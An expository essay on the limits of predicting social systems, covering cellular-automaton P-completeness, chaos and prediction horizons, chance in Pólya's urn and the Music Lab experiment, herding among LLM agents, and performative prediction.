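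Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Under this rule, a white cell takes the colour of its right neighbour, and a black cell stays black unless both neighbours are black. Matthew Cook had already shown that Rule 110 is Turing-complete, but his construction could take exponentially longer than the computation it simulated, so a fast way of predicting Rule 110 might not have sped up the original computation. Neary and Woods found a construction with only a polynomial slowdown, which was enough to prove P-completeness.

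### Building a computer from majority votes

In a majority-vote cellular automaton, each cell adopts the state that most of its neighbourhood has. Moore proved in *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* (1997) that predicting these automata is P-complete in three or more dimensions, even though the rule tends to smooth out differences and so seems unpromising for computation.

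In three dimensions, a cell has six neighbours and a vote of its own, so it needs four votes out of seven to be on. Moore's wire is a trough with walls of cells that stay on. Each cell along the bottom is off and has three votes for being on, one short of a majority. When one of these cells comes on, it gives the next cell its fourth vote, so the signal travels down the wire. A signal stands for "true" and no signal for "false".

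The gates are junctions where three wires meet at a central cell:

- In an AND gate, two of the central cell's neighbours are permanently on. It needs two more votes, so signals must arrive along both input wires.
- In an OR gate, three neighbours are permanently on, and one signal is enough.

Once a cell turns on, it stays on, so the two inputs to an AND gate can arrive at different times. Where two wires need to cross, one passes over the other.

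In two dimensions, wires cannot pass over one another. Evaluating circuits of AND and OR gates whose wires never cross is in NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel, so Moore conjectured that the two-dimensional majority rule could also be predicted by a fast parallel method. In October 2026, Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson proved in *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* that the conjecture is false unless P equals NC.

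Their solution encodes "true" and "false" in the timing of signals. Both values send a signal along the wire, but a false signal arrives two steps later. An AND gate sends an on-time signal only if both inputs were on time, while an OR gate needs only one on-time input. Two signals can meet at a crossing without changing their timing. Each gate fits into a block of 153 by 153 cells, which takes 298 steps to produce its output.

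The same automaton is easy to predict in other respects. Earlier theorems show that on an n-by-n grid whose opposite edges are joined, every starting state leads, within a number of steps proportional to n², either to a state that never changes or to two states that alternate forever. A forecaster can know that the grid will end in one of these two ways without examining the starting state, even though finding one cell's state at a given step is P-complete. In one dimension, even the exact state is easy to find, because two neighbouring cells in the same state never change, and stretches of alternating cells shrink steadily from their ends.

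### Is P different from NC?

All these results depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NC. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson still treated the question as open in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include P and NC.

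Fortnow's post also mentions a reason not to assume that P and NC differ. If a small circuit of additions and multiplications computes a polynomial of moderate degree, one can always rearrange it so that its depth grows only as the square of a logarithm, which means that no such computation is inherently sequential. Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates may well be different, but no one has proved it.

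### Harder questions and longer horizons

When prediction is P-complete, simulation is still feasible. This can change with the order in which agents update. *PSPACE-Completeness of Majority Automata Networks* (Goles, Montealegre and colleagues, 2015) shows this for majority voting on networks, where the problem is to predict whether a particular inactive agent will ever become active. If all n agents update together, or strictly one at a time, the network settles within about n² steps, so simulation quickly gives the answer. If the agents update in groups, one group after another, the network can enter a cycle whose length grows faster than any power of n.

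The question is then PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input's size, however long it takes. The proof constructs a network that repeatedly evaluates a circuit, feeding the outputs back in as inputs each time. If PSPACE is larger than P, as most computer scientists believe, no method, including simulation, can always answer the question in polynomial time.

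Some questions about infinite grids have no general solution method. Cells in Life Without Death come alive as in the Game of Life but never die. In *Life Without Death is P-complete*, Griffeath and Moore proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether this automaton will stop changing, if the starting pattern may include an endlessly repeating background. The background can hold an infinite circuit that simulates a computer, and the pattern stops changing only if the computer halts.

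Continuous systems can be undecidable too. In 1990 Moore showed that a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional landscape of forces can simulate any computer. No algorithm can therefore answer every question about where the particle will eventually go. Unlike chaos, this obstacle remains even when the starting point is known exactly. However, the construction stores the computer's memory in the infinite digits of the particle's position, so even slight noise would erase most of it.

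Undecidability does not arise for a finite population that follows a fixed rule without chance. If each of n agents has two possible states, the population has at most 2ⁿ states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same sequence of states. Simulation can therefore answer any question about its long-run behaviour in principle, although it might take impractically long.

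### From irreducibility to unpredictable outcomes

These theorems are often taken to show that nobody can predict a complex society without simulating it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Some systems with simple rules can carry out any computation.
2. No method can predict such a system with substantially less work than running it.
3. Real populations of interacting agents are systems of this kind, in the states in which we find them.
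4. If there is no shortcut to a population's exact state, there is none to its macro outcomes.
5. Therefore, only simulation can predict the macro outcomes of real populations.

The first premise is true, as the Game of Life and Rule 110 show.

No program can work out what every other program will have output after t steps while taking far fewer than t steps itself. If one could, someone could write a program that runs this predictor on its own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction by step t. This argument underlies the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, and it does not depend on whether P equals NC. But it only rules out a single method that is fast for every program. The conclusion is weaker still for Rule 110, because Rule 110 takes extra steps to imitate other computers. The work needed to predict it must grow at least as fast as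 some power of the number of steps, but that power could be small.

P-completeness also leaves room for useful shortcuts. Moore notes that even if P and NC are different, a parallel method might reduce t rounds to some smaller power of t. If that power were the square root, for example, a million rounds would become a thousand. Researchers had already found a similar speed-up for a P-complete model of how particles stick together in branching clusters. Moore conjectured that no such speed-up exists for majority voting in three or more dimensions, but did not prove it.

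The third premise has the least support. Researchers have proved Turing-completeness for only a few automata, and Wolfram's extension of the idea to natural processes is a conjecture. The majority rule is a plausible social rule that can support computation, but only from a carefully constructed starting state. P-completeness concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about the states that a population is likely to be in. Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson cite work by Gärtner and Zehmakan, who studied the two-dimensional majority rule with random starting states, identified when the cells reach consensus and when both opinions survive, and estimated how long this takes.

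The fourth premise is false in general. The majority rule always leads to a fixed state or an alternation between two states, even though the exact state at a given step can be hard to find. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld also found that grouping cells into blocks can turn an apparently irreducible automaton into a predictable one.

Some macro outcomes are as hard to predict as the details. In Life Without Death, certain patterns grow into long straight "ladders", and one ladder can block another, which works as a logic gate. Griffeath and Moore arranged a circuit so that every ladder eventually stops except the one carrying the output. The whole pattern then grows forever if the output is true and stops growing if it is false. Predicting this macro outcome, whether a pattern grows without limit, is therefore at least as hard as any problem in P. Something similar could happen in a society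 if one person's decision could set off a cascade and that decision depended on a long chain of earlier ones.

The theorems establish that no fast method can predict every system from every starting state, though some of them depend on the assumption that P and NC differ. A forecaster who wants a rough answer about a typical case may still find a shortcut, so the theorems do not show that predicting macro outcomes always requires simulation.

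### Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma

Bedau relied on irreducibility to make weak emergence an objective matter. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that it cannot do this job, because it rules out prediction only by the highest possible standards. This is true, in Tabatabaei Ghomi's view, of each of the main ways to make the idea precise:

- If irreducibility comes from the halting problem, it excludes only a single method for all cases, and several methods could still cover most of the cases that matter.
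- If it means that no method has a lower rate of growth, it guarantees nothing about short runs. A method with a worse rate of growth can still be faster at first. Adding bacteria one at a time, for example, beats an inefficient version of the doubling method for up to ten generations.
- If it means that prediction is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, it applies only to exact answers. Finding the shortest tour of many towns is NP-hard, but finding a reasonably short one is often easy. Nobody has proved that NP-hard problems lack fast exact methods either, since P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

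Scientific prediction does not meet such standards and does not need to. Meteorologists grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. In the version Tabatabaei Ghomi uses, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. Suppose it rains on ten days in a row and two forecasters each get six of the days right. One always claims to be 60% sure and scores 0.48, while the other always claims to be 90% sure and scores 0.66. Both fall well short of perfection, but the first is clearly better, so predictability is a matter of degree.

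This leaves defenders of weak emergence with a dilemma. If they insist on perfectly accurate and complete prediction, as Bedau did in 2008, then everything in nature is emergent, because nobody can predict any physical system perfectly, and the concept is useless. If they accept ordinary standards of prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a phenomenon is unpredictable, and whether it counts as emergent depends on how much accuracy someone wants.

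Treating emergence as a matter of degree does not remove the problem, according to Tabatabaei Ghomi. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure emergence by the amount of simulation a derivation needs. But Hovda admitted that this amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as one step. The measure would partly reflect these choices, not just the phenomenon.

Bedau's best reply is to distinguish measurement error from the lack of a shortcut. Nobody can predict a real pendulum perfectly, because nobody can measure its starting position perfectly. But given an ideal pendulum's starting position, a formula gives every later one without simulating the swings. Bedau's definition takes the starting facts as given, so the pendulum is not weakly emergent even by the strictest standard, and neither is Rule 90. The strict standard therefore does not make everything emergent, because the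 concept would still separate these systems from any that have no shortcut.

Philippe Huneman's different version of the theory requires both irreducible details and stable large-scale regularities for emergence. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that if coarse-graining is what makes an emergent phenomenon predictable, someone has to decide how much of it to allow. Huneman could answer that this decision only specifies which question is being asked. Once we have specified the outcome, the accuracy and the range of starting states, whether a shortcut exists is a mathematical fact. The two-dimensional majority rule fits Huneman's description well: if P and NC are different, there is no fast parallel method for computing its exact state, but its long-run behaviour is simple. Hovda's difficulty also becomes less serious if we compare how the number of steps grows. The number itself depends on the formal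 language, but switching between standard kinds of computer does not turn logarithmic growth into power-law growth.

These replies preserve an objective difference between mathematical models, but they do not show that real populations are unpredictable. A growth rate describes what happens as problems grow without limit. Someone forecasting a single election needs an answer for one population of fixed size, and an error of a percentage point may not matter.

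## Chaos and chance as separate obstacles

Irreducibility limits how quickly a forecaster can calculate an outcome, but even unlimited computing power would not guarantee a correct forecast. In a chaotic system, small errors in the measured starting state grow until the forecast is useless. In a partly random system, the outcome depends on random events that have not happened yet. In both cases, two populations that look identical at first can end up very different.

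### The prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds while small differences between starting states grow exponentially. If two copies of the system start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after time t is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt).

The growth rate λ is the Lyapunov exponent. *Car-following Models and Congestion Control with Followerstopper on a Ring-Road* (2025), a study of traffic, explains that a positive value suggests chaos. A chaotic system must also stay within bounds, because errors can grow in very predictable systems too. If bacteria double every generation, an error in the first count also doubles every generation, but a 1% error remains 1% of the count.

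Let Δ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose that errors in a forecast of public opinion double every day, so that λ = ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. A pollster measures support for a policy to within 0.1 percentage points and can tolerate an error of 10 points. The forecast horizon is then ln(100)/0.69, or about 6.6 days. A measurement ten times as accurate extends the horizon to only about 10 days, and each further tenfold improvement adds another 3.3 days. A 30-day forecast would need a measurement about ten million times as accurate as the original, which means an error of less than one person in the world's population.

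Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, use 1/λ as a rough prediction horizon, which is 1.4 days in this example. They point out that a forecaster can sometimes predict without equations by finding a past state close to the present one and looking at what followed. This works for about as long as nearby paths stay close. In practice, noise and model errors limit predictability further.

### Chaotic systems with a formula

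The doubling map is a chaotic system that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops any whole-number part. After n steps, the result is the fractional part of 2ⁿ times the starting number. Starting from 1/7, the values 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 repeat every three steps. One million leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the value at step one million is 2/7.

This formula does not help someone who has measured the starting number imperfectly. Rounding 1/7 to 0.143 introduces an error of 1/7,000, which doubles at every step. By step ten, the true value is about 0.286 and the forecast is 0.432. Ordinary simulation also fails, because standard computer arithmetic stores only 53 significant binary digits and each doubling uses one up. A simulation that starts from 1/7 therefore reaches exactly 0 within 55 steps.

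The logistic map, a simple model of a population limited by crowding, replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step when it is at its most chaotic setting. A formula also gives its value after any number of steps. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle. After n steps, the value is sin²(2ⁿθ₀), where θ₀ is the starting angle.

Both maps are chaotic without being computationally irreducible. A system can also be hard to calculate even when its starting state is known exactly. Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, but nobody knows a fast way to find a distant cell in its centre column.

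### Predicting averages without predicting the path

The long-run behaviour of a chaotic system can be much easier to predict than its path. In the logistic map, repeatedly doubling the angle and folding it back into the range from 0 to 90 degrees spreads it evenly over that range. Since x is below 0.1 when the angle is below 18.4 degrees, the map spends 18.4/90 of its time, or about 20.5%, below 0.1. This is true for almost every starting point. One exception is 0.75, which never changes.

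Large systems can have predictable averages at every moment. Sornette and Osorio give the example of the air in a room, where each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a simple law relates pressure to volume and temperature.

It is unclear whether real societies are chaotic in this sense. Mathematical models of societies can be chaotic, including some in which agents learn by playing games against one another. But chaos is hard to establish outside a model. Good data are lacking, and Lohse adds that researchers may not know where the system ends or which variables describe it, and that outside events and deliberate reforms keep disturbing it. A failed social forecast is therefore weak evidence of chaos, especially since chance can produce the same failure.

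### Pólya's urn

Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how chance can have lasting effects. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The process could represent people choosing between two products, if each newcomer copies a randomly chosen earlier customer.

The probability of drawing red, red and then blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders with two reds and one blue have the same probability, so the chance of exactly two reds in three draws is 1/4. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also 1/4 each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1).

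The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. It has a 20% chance of settling between 40% and 60%. With 1,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, by contrast, the share of heads would almost certainly fall in that range. The forecaster already knows the urn's rule and its exact starting state, so better measurement would not improve the prediction.

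Waiting to see some draws does improve the prediction, because early draws have a large influence on later ones. If the first ball is red, there is a 75% chance that red will have the majority in the long run. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the expected final share is about 70%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. The influence of early draws depends on how many balls the urn starts with. With 100 balls of each colour, the standard deviation of the final share is 3.5 points, compared with 29 points when there is one of each.

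In a computer simulation, the draws come from a random-number generator, and rerunning the simulation from the same seed, or starting number, reproduces the whole history. A forecaster who knew the seed could predict every draw, but nobody has such a seed for a real population.

### Music Lab

Real markets have only one history, so it is hard to tell how much of a product's success was due to chance. To address this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download.

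The researchers randomly assigned about 20% of participants to an independent group, whose members saw no information about other people's choices. The rest went into eight "worlds", where they could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 members, and every song started with no downloads. The researchers ran this design twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order. In the second experiment, participants in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

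Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Some difference would arise even without social influence, because each song in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per world on average. They therefore split the independent group randomly into halves 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves. In both experiments, the worlds differed significantly more than the halves did. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

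Unpredictability was greater with the ranked list, which the researchers attribute to stronger social influence. This comparison between experiments is weaker evidence than the comparison within each one. The share of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. A ranked list also makes popular songs easier to find, so people may choose them without caring what others think.

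Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have inherent limits on prediction, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". That claim is too strong if "information" includes exactly who will arrive, in what order, and how each person will respond, because the eight worlds contained different people, who were alike only on average. But no real forecaster has that information, and the experiment shows that knowing the songs' appeal and the population's general tastes is not enough to predict the outcome.

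### Skill and luck in online cascades

Martin and colleagues describe success as a mixture of skill and luck. Skill includes every stable quality of a product or person, and luck is the variation that remains among cases with equal skill. If luck accounts for a fraction F of the variance in success, even a perfect model can explain only the fraction 1 − F of that variance.

Martin and colleagues tested how much of the variance in how often people shared a tweet a model could explain, using 852 million tweets containing links, posted in February 2015. Features of the content alone explained less than 5%. Adding information about the user raised the figure to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete data. The success of the user's earlier tweets alone explained almost as much as all the features together. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variance is due to luck. This is plausible,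 but a feature that nobody measured could also account for some of it.

Their simulations avoid this problem because the researchers set the skill themselves. They simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users, where each item had a fixed chance of passing from one user to the next. When all items were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew everything about the starting conditions could explain about 93% of the variance. Most of that variance came from differences between the users who started the cascades.

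When contagiousness varied by 15% between items, the limit fell to 60%, even though the forecaster knew each item's exact value. This is probably because more contagious items produce larger cascades, whose sizes vary more by chance. Errors in estimating contagiousness also lowered the limit, in one setting from 80% to below 60% as the error rose from 20% to 30%. These percentages depend on the simulated network, but they show that chance and imperfect measurement can each limit the same forecast on its own.

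### Repeated runs with LLM agents

Researchers can repeat such experiments many times with LLM agents, whose decisions come from a large language model. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab for 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent chose four of 48 newly written songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, and the rest were divided into 16 worlds of 720 agents each, where they could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight ranked them by recommendation count.

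Without social information, random halves of each model's population made almost identical recommendations, but with it the worlds diverged. When songs were listed in random order, all 13 models were more unpredictable than the people in Music Lab. When songs were ranked, ten models were more unpredictable than people, and Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable. For every model, the choices of the first 30 agents in a ranked world predicted later choices better than the songs' independent popularity did. As with Pólya's urn, a forecaster could learn a lot from the early choices.

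The human populations also corrected themselves more reliably. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds, downloads in the second half matched the independent group's preferences more closely than those in the first half. Among LLM agents in ranked worlds, the average change was close to zero. The comparison with humans is approximate because people heard the songs and could choose how many to try. Outcomes were more predictable for models that scored higher on a general capability index, so results from newer models may vary less.

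These worlds differed because of chance. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, separated chance from sensitivity to the starting state. They had committees of five agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. They ran the discussions on their own computer with all randomness removed, so repeating a discussion gave exactly the same result. They then reworded or reformatted each question without changing its meaning. The committees' preferences drifted apart over the rounds, and the final decision often changed.

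Committees that used commercial models also varied when the researchers repeated the same question, even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most likely next word. One possible reason, which *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examines, is that different hardware rounds numbers differently. On one health-policy question, the distance between repeated runs grew by about 2% per round when all agents used the same model and had no special roles, and by about 10% when they used different models. Over the 17 rounds measured, these rates multiply the distance by about 1.5 and 5. New random differences can enter at every round, however, so this growth does not measure chaos alone.

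The horizon formula may not suit language models, because they produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small internal change has no visible effect unless it changes a token, and then the text may diverge suddenly. *Chaos in reason* (2026) concludes that this prevents a reliable overall estimate of the Lyapunov exponent. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) tested the effect by disturbing a model's internal state during a committee discussion. When the two most likely tokens were nearly tied, 604 of 5,120 disturbances changed the text within the next ten tokens, compared with none of 2,560 when one token was clearly ahead. They followed 15 of the changes to the end of the discussion, and three altered the final decision.

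Some of the variation exists before agents interact. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of single agents and found that test scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. In populations, the amount of variation can depend on the model. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents try to agree on a word, running each setting 10 to 15 times. For one type of model, a few runs took so much longer than the rest that the researchers reported medians instead of means. Because one run may not predict the next, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated an online forum 30 times with identical settings and different seeds.

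### Four obstacles and their remedies

Chaos, chance and irreducibility are obstacles to prediction whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. A fourth obstacle arises when people change their behaviour in response to a forecast. Any combination of the four can affect the same population, and each rules out different questions.

| Obstacle | What causes it | What would remove it | What stays predictable |
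|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small errors in the starting state grow exponentially | An exact starting state and an exact model; better measurement only delays the failure | The path up to the horizon, and often long-run averages |
| Chance | Random events affect the outcome, and feedback can make their effects last | Knowing the random events in advance; weaker feedback reduces their effect | The probabilities of different outcomes, and often the later course once the early events are known |
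| Irreducibility | No method finds the result with substantially less work than running the process | Nothing, for the exact result; a fast enough computer can still finish before the real system does | Anything a simulation can reach in time, and sometimes large-scale outcomes that have a shortcut |
| Reaction to the forecast | People learn of the forecast and act differently | Keeping the forecast secret, or correctly including the reaction in it | Outcomes that the audience cannot affect, and forecasts that remain true after publication |

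## Public predictions that change behaviour

When people act on a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of the outcome. Drivers who hear that a road will be clear may switch to it until it is congested, which makes the forecast self-defeating. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling, as when a website's operators predict that a video will be popular and display it prominently, so more people watch it.

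In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the result (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

### The theorem of 1954

Two works published in 1954 gave a more hopeful answer. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. They distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret, from public ones, which can change the outcome, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts.

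Let p be the announced forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. Since the outcome also lies between 0 and 1, R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If R is continuous (has no jumps), the difference must be zero for some p, so at least one forecast would come true if announced. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

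Suppose a company announces that a share p of its customers will adopt a new payment app, and the share who then adopt it is 0.3 + 0.5p. If the company announces 30%, 45% adopt the app. The announcement is correct only if p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6, or 60%.

### Jumps, multiple answers and unknown reactions

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast to announce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that could describe a disease outbreak. If the forecast probability of an outbreak is at least 50%, officials take measures that are certain to prevent it. Otherwise the outbreak is certain to happen, so no forecast can match the true probability. Such thresholds are common. For instance, doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level.

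R has jumps in any finite population, because the number of people who adopt an app can change only by whole numbers. The jumps matter little if people change their minds at different forecasts. If 1,000 people each change their minds at a different forecast, some announcement will be within about 0.05 percentage points of the result. But if they all do so at the same forecast, every announcement may be badly wrong.

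In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

In other cases, several forecasts would come true if announced. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to, and a forecast that a share p will withdraw leads a share 3p² − 2p³ to do so. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are then all correct. A forecaster who starts at 40% and keeps announcing the latest result as the next forecast will approach 0%, while one who starts at 60% will approach 100%. The theorem gives no basis for choosing among the correct forecasts, although the choice determines whether the bank survives.

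The forecaster also has to know the function R. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the announcement, which forecasters may never find out. If customers trust the app company less than it thinks, adoption might be 0.3 + 0.2p. Announcing 60% would then produce 42%, and the correct announcement would be 37.5%.

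A forecaster can sometimes find the answer by trial and error. In the original app example, if the forecaster announces 30% and then announces each new result, the results are 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, and the error halves each time. But this works only if the same situation recurs and people react the same way each time, and an election happens only once.

### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

Publishing an accurate forecast can do harm. A public prediction of a bank run, for example, can lead depositors to withdraw their money, so that the prediction comes true and the bank fails. Other forecasts are useful because they help people prevent the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes how some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. If the help works, these students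 graduate and the prediction turns out to be wrong.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs a case in which a calibrated forecast has the largest possible error. An event's true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is exactly right. But if the forecaster chooses at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it, the event happens about half the time, as forecast.

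The average squared error of these forecasts is about 0.25, because they don't indicate when the event will happen. A forecaster who always announces 0% has an average squared error of 0.01, since the event then happens 1% of the time. That forecast is slightly miscalibrated, but announcing it makes the event almost certain not to happen. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone wanted the event to happen, which neither calibration nor squared error takes into account.

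### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. They consider a predictive model with adjustable parameters, such as a bank's model of which customers will default. Using the model changes people's behaviour and therefore the data that the bank later collects. A loss function measures the model's errors. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of successful model:

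- A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that result from using it. Retraining on those data would give the same model again.
- An optimal model has the lowest loss when each possible model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

One of their examples, with specific numbers filled in, shows the difference. A shop has two types of customer. If it forecasts a 50% chance of a purchase for everyone, 70% of one type and 30% of the other buy. For each percentage point the forecast for a type rises or falls, the share of that type who buy rises or falls by 0.2 points. The stable forecast for the keener type is 75%, because 75% of them then buy. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, although only 77% then buy. It overstates the purchase rate but makes customers' behaviour more predictable, which reduces the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

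Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of reducing error "steering", as opposed to learning. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model generates never show that a different model would do better.

In practice, companies often respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

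ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can change per unit change in the model's parameters. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For the app forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves with each retraining, as it did in the trial-and-error calculation. After ten rounds, a forecast that started at 30% is within 0.03 percentage points of the correct 60%. In the outbreak example, no value of ε is large enough to account for the jump, and retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 0% and 100%.

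Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models are close together if the data react weakly enough to the model and the loss is sharply curved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, when each model is judged on the data that result from deploying it. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so the convergence condition still holds.

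### Randomised forecasts and other extensions

Later work has weakened the assumption that people react smoothly, which Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call "patently false in practice". Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster can always achieve calibration by randomising, even if R has jumps. In the outbreak example, the forecaster could choose at random between 49% and 50%. The outbreak would then happen about half the time, although every forecast would be off by about 50 percentage points. The forecasts would therefore be calibrated but give the public little useful information.

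Randomising can also produce stability. Finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of fixed-point problems that most computer scientists expect have no fast general method. But a stable mixture, in which the forecaster picks one of several models at random each time, always exists. With earlier methods for finding one, halving the permitted error multiplied the number of trials needed on the real population. With Farina and Perdomo's method, it only adds a number of trials roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This matters to a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. However, the method assumes a convex loss, which large neural networks do not have, and their millions of parameters would still require far too many trials.

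Other extensions model a forecast's readers more realistically. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe models in which people adapt gradually, as loan applicants might while they learn how a bank makes decisions. A forecast designed for their eventual behaviour may be poor in the meantime. People also usually see only a model's predictions, not its parameters. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider forecasts tested on a sample, such as an app's existing users. In the worst case, the predictions come true in the sample while the wider population does the opposite, so the test is misleading.

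### Evidence from elections and traffic

Direct measurements of R are scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how people respond to a range of models, and collecting one could be expensive or unethical. The Music Lab experiment measured something similar, since its download counts influenced later listeners much as a published poll might influence voters, but the counts were records of past choices rather than forecasts.

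For elections, even the direction of the reaction is uncertain. Voters may move towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* examines elections held over several days, in which later voters could know earlier results, and notes that researchers still dispute which effect is normal.

*Managing travel demand* (2016) used mobile phone data to simulate travel recommendations that took congestion into account. If all travellers followed them, congestion time fell by 52%, but a measure of how well the recommendations suited travellers fell by 31%. At 80% compliance, congestion time still fell by 47%, and the suitability measure fell by 23%. These compliance rates were inputs to the simulation, so the results do not show how many real travellers would follow the advice.

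Route advice that ignores its own effect on traffic can make traffic worse. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) modelled drivers who either followed an app or kept to fixed preferences. Traffic always settled into a stable pattern, but for some shares of app users, the roads could not carry everyone and a queue built up at the starting point.

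### Can a reader always defeat a prediction?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the event it predicts. One example is a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Traders who believe it will sell on the third day, so the fall comes early. This makes the forecast wrong, but a different forecast might give traders no reason to change their plans.

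Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. His argument concerns a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information and can do the same calculations. If the information implied that the chooser would pick option A, the chooser would work this out and pick something else. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. Allowing for the chooser's contrariness does not help, because the chooser can allow for that too.

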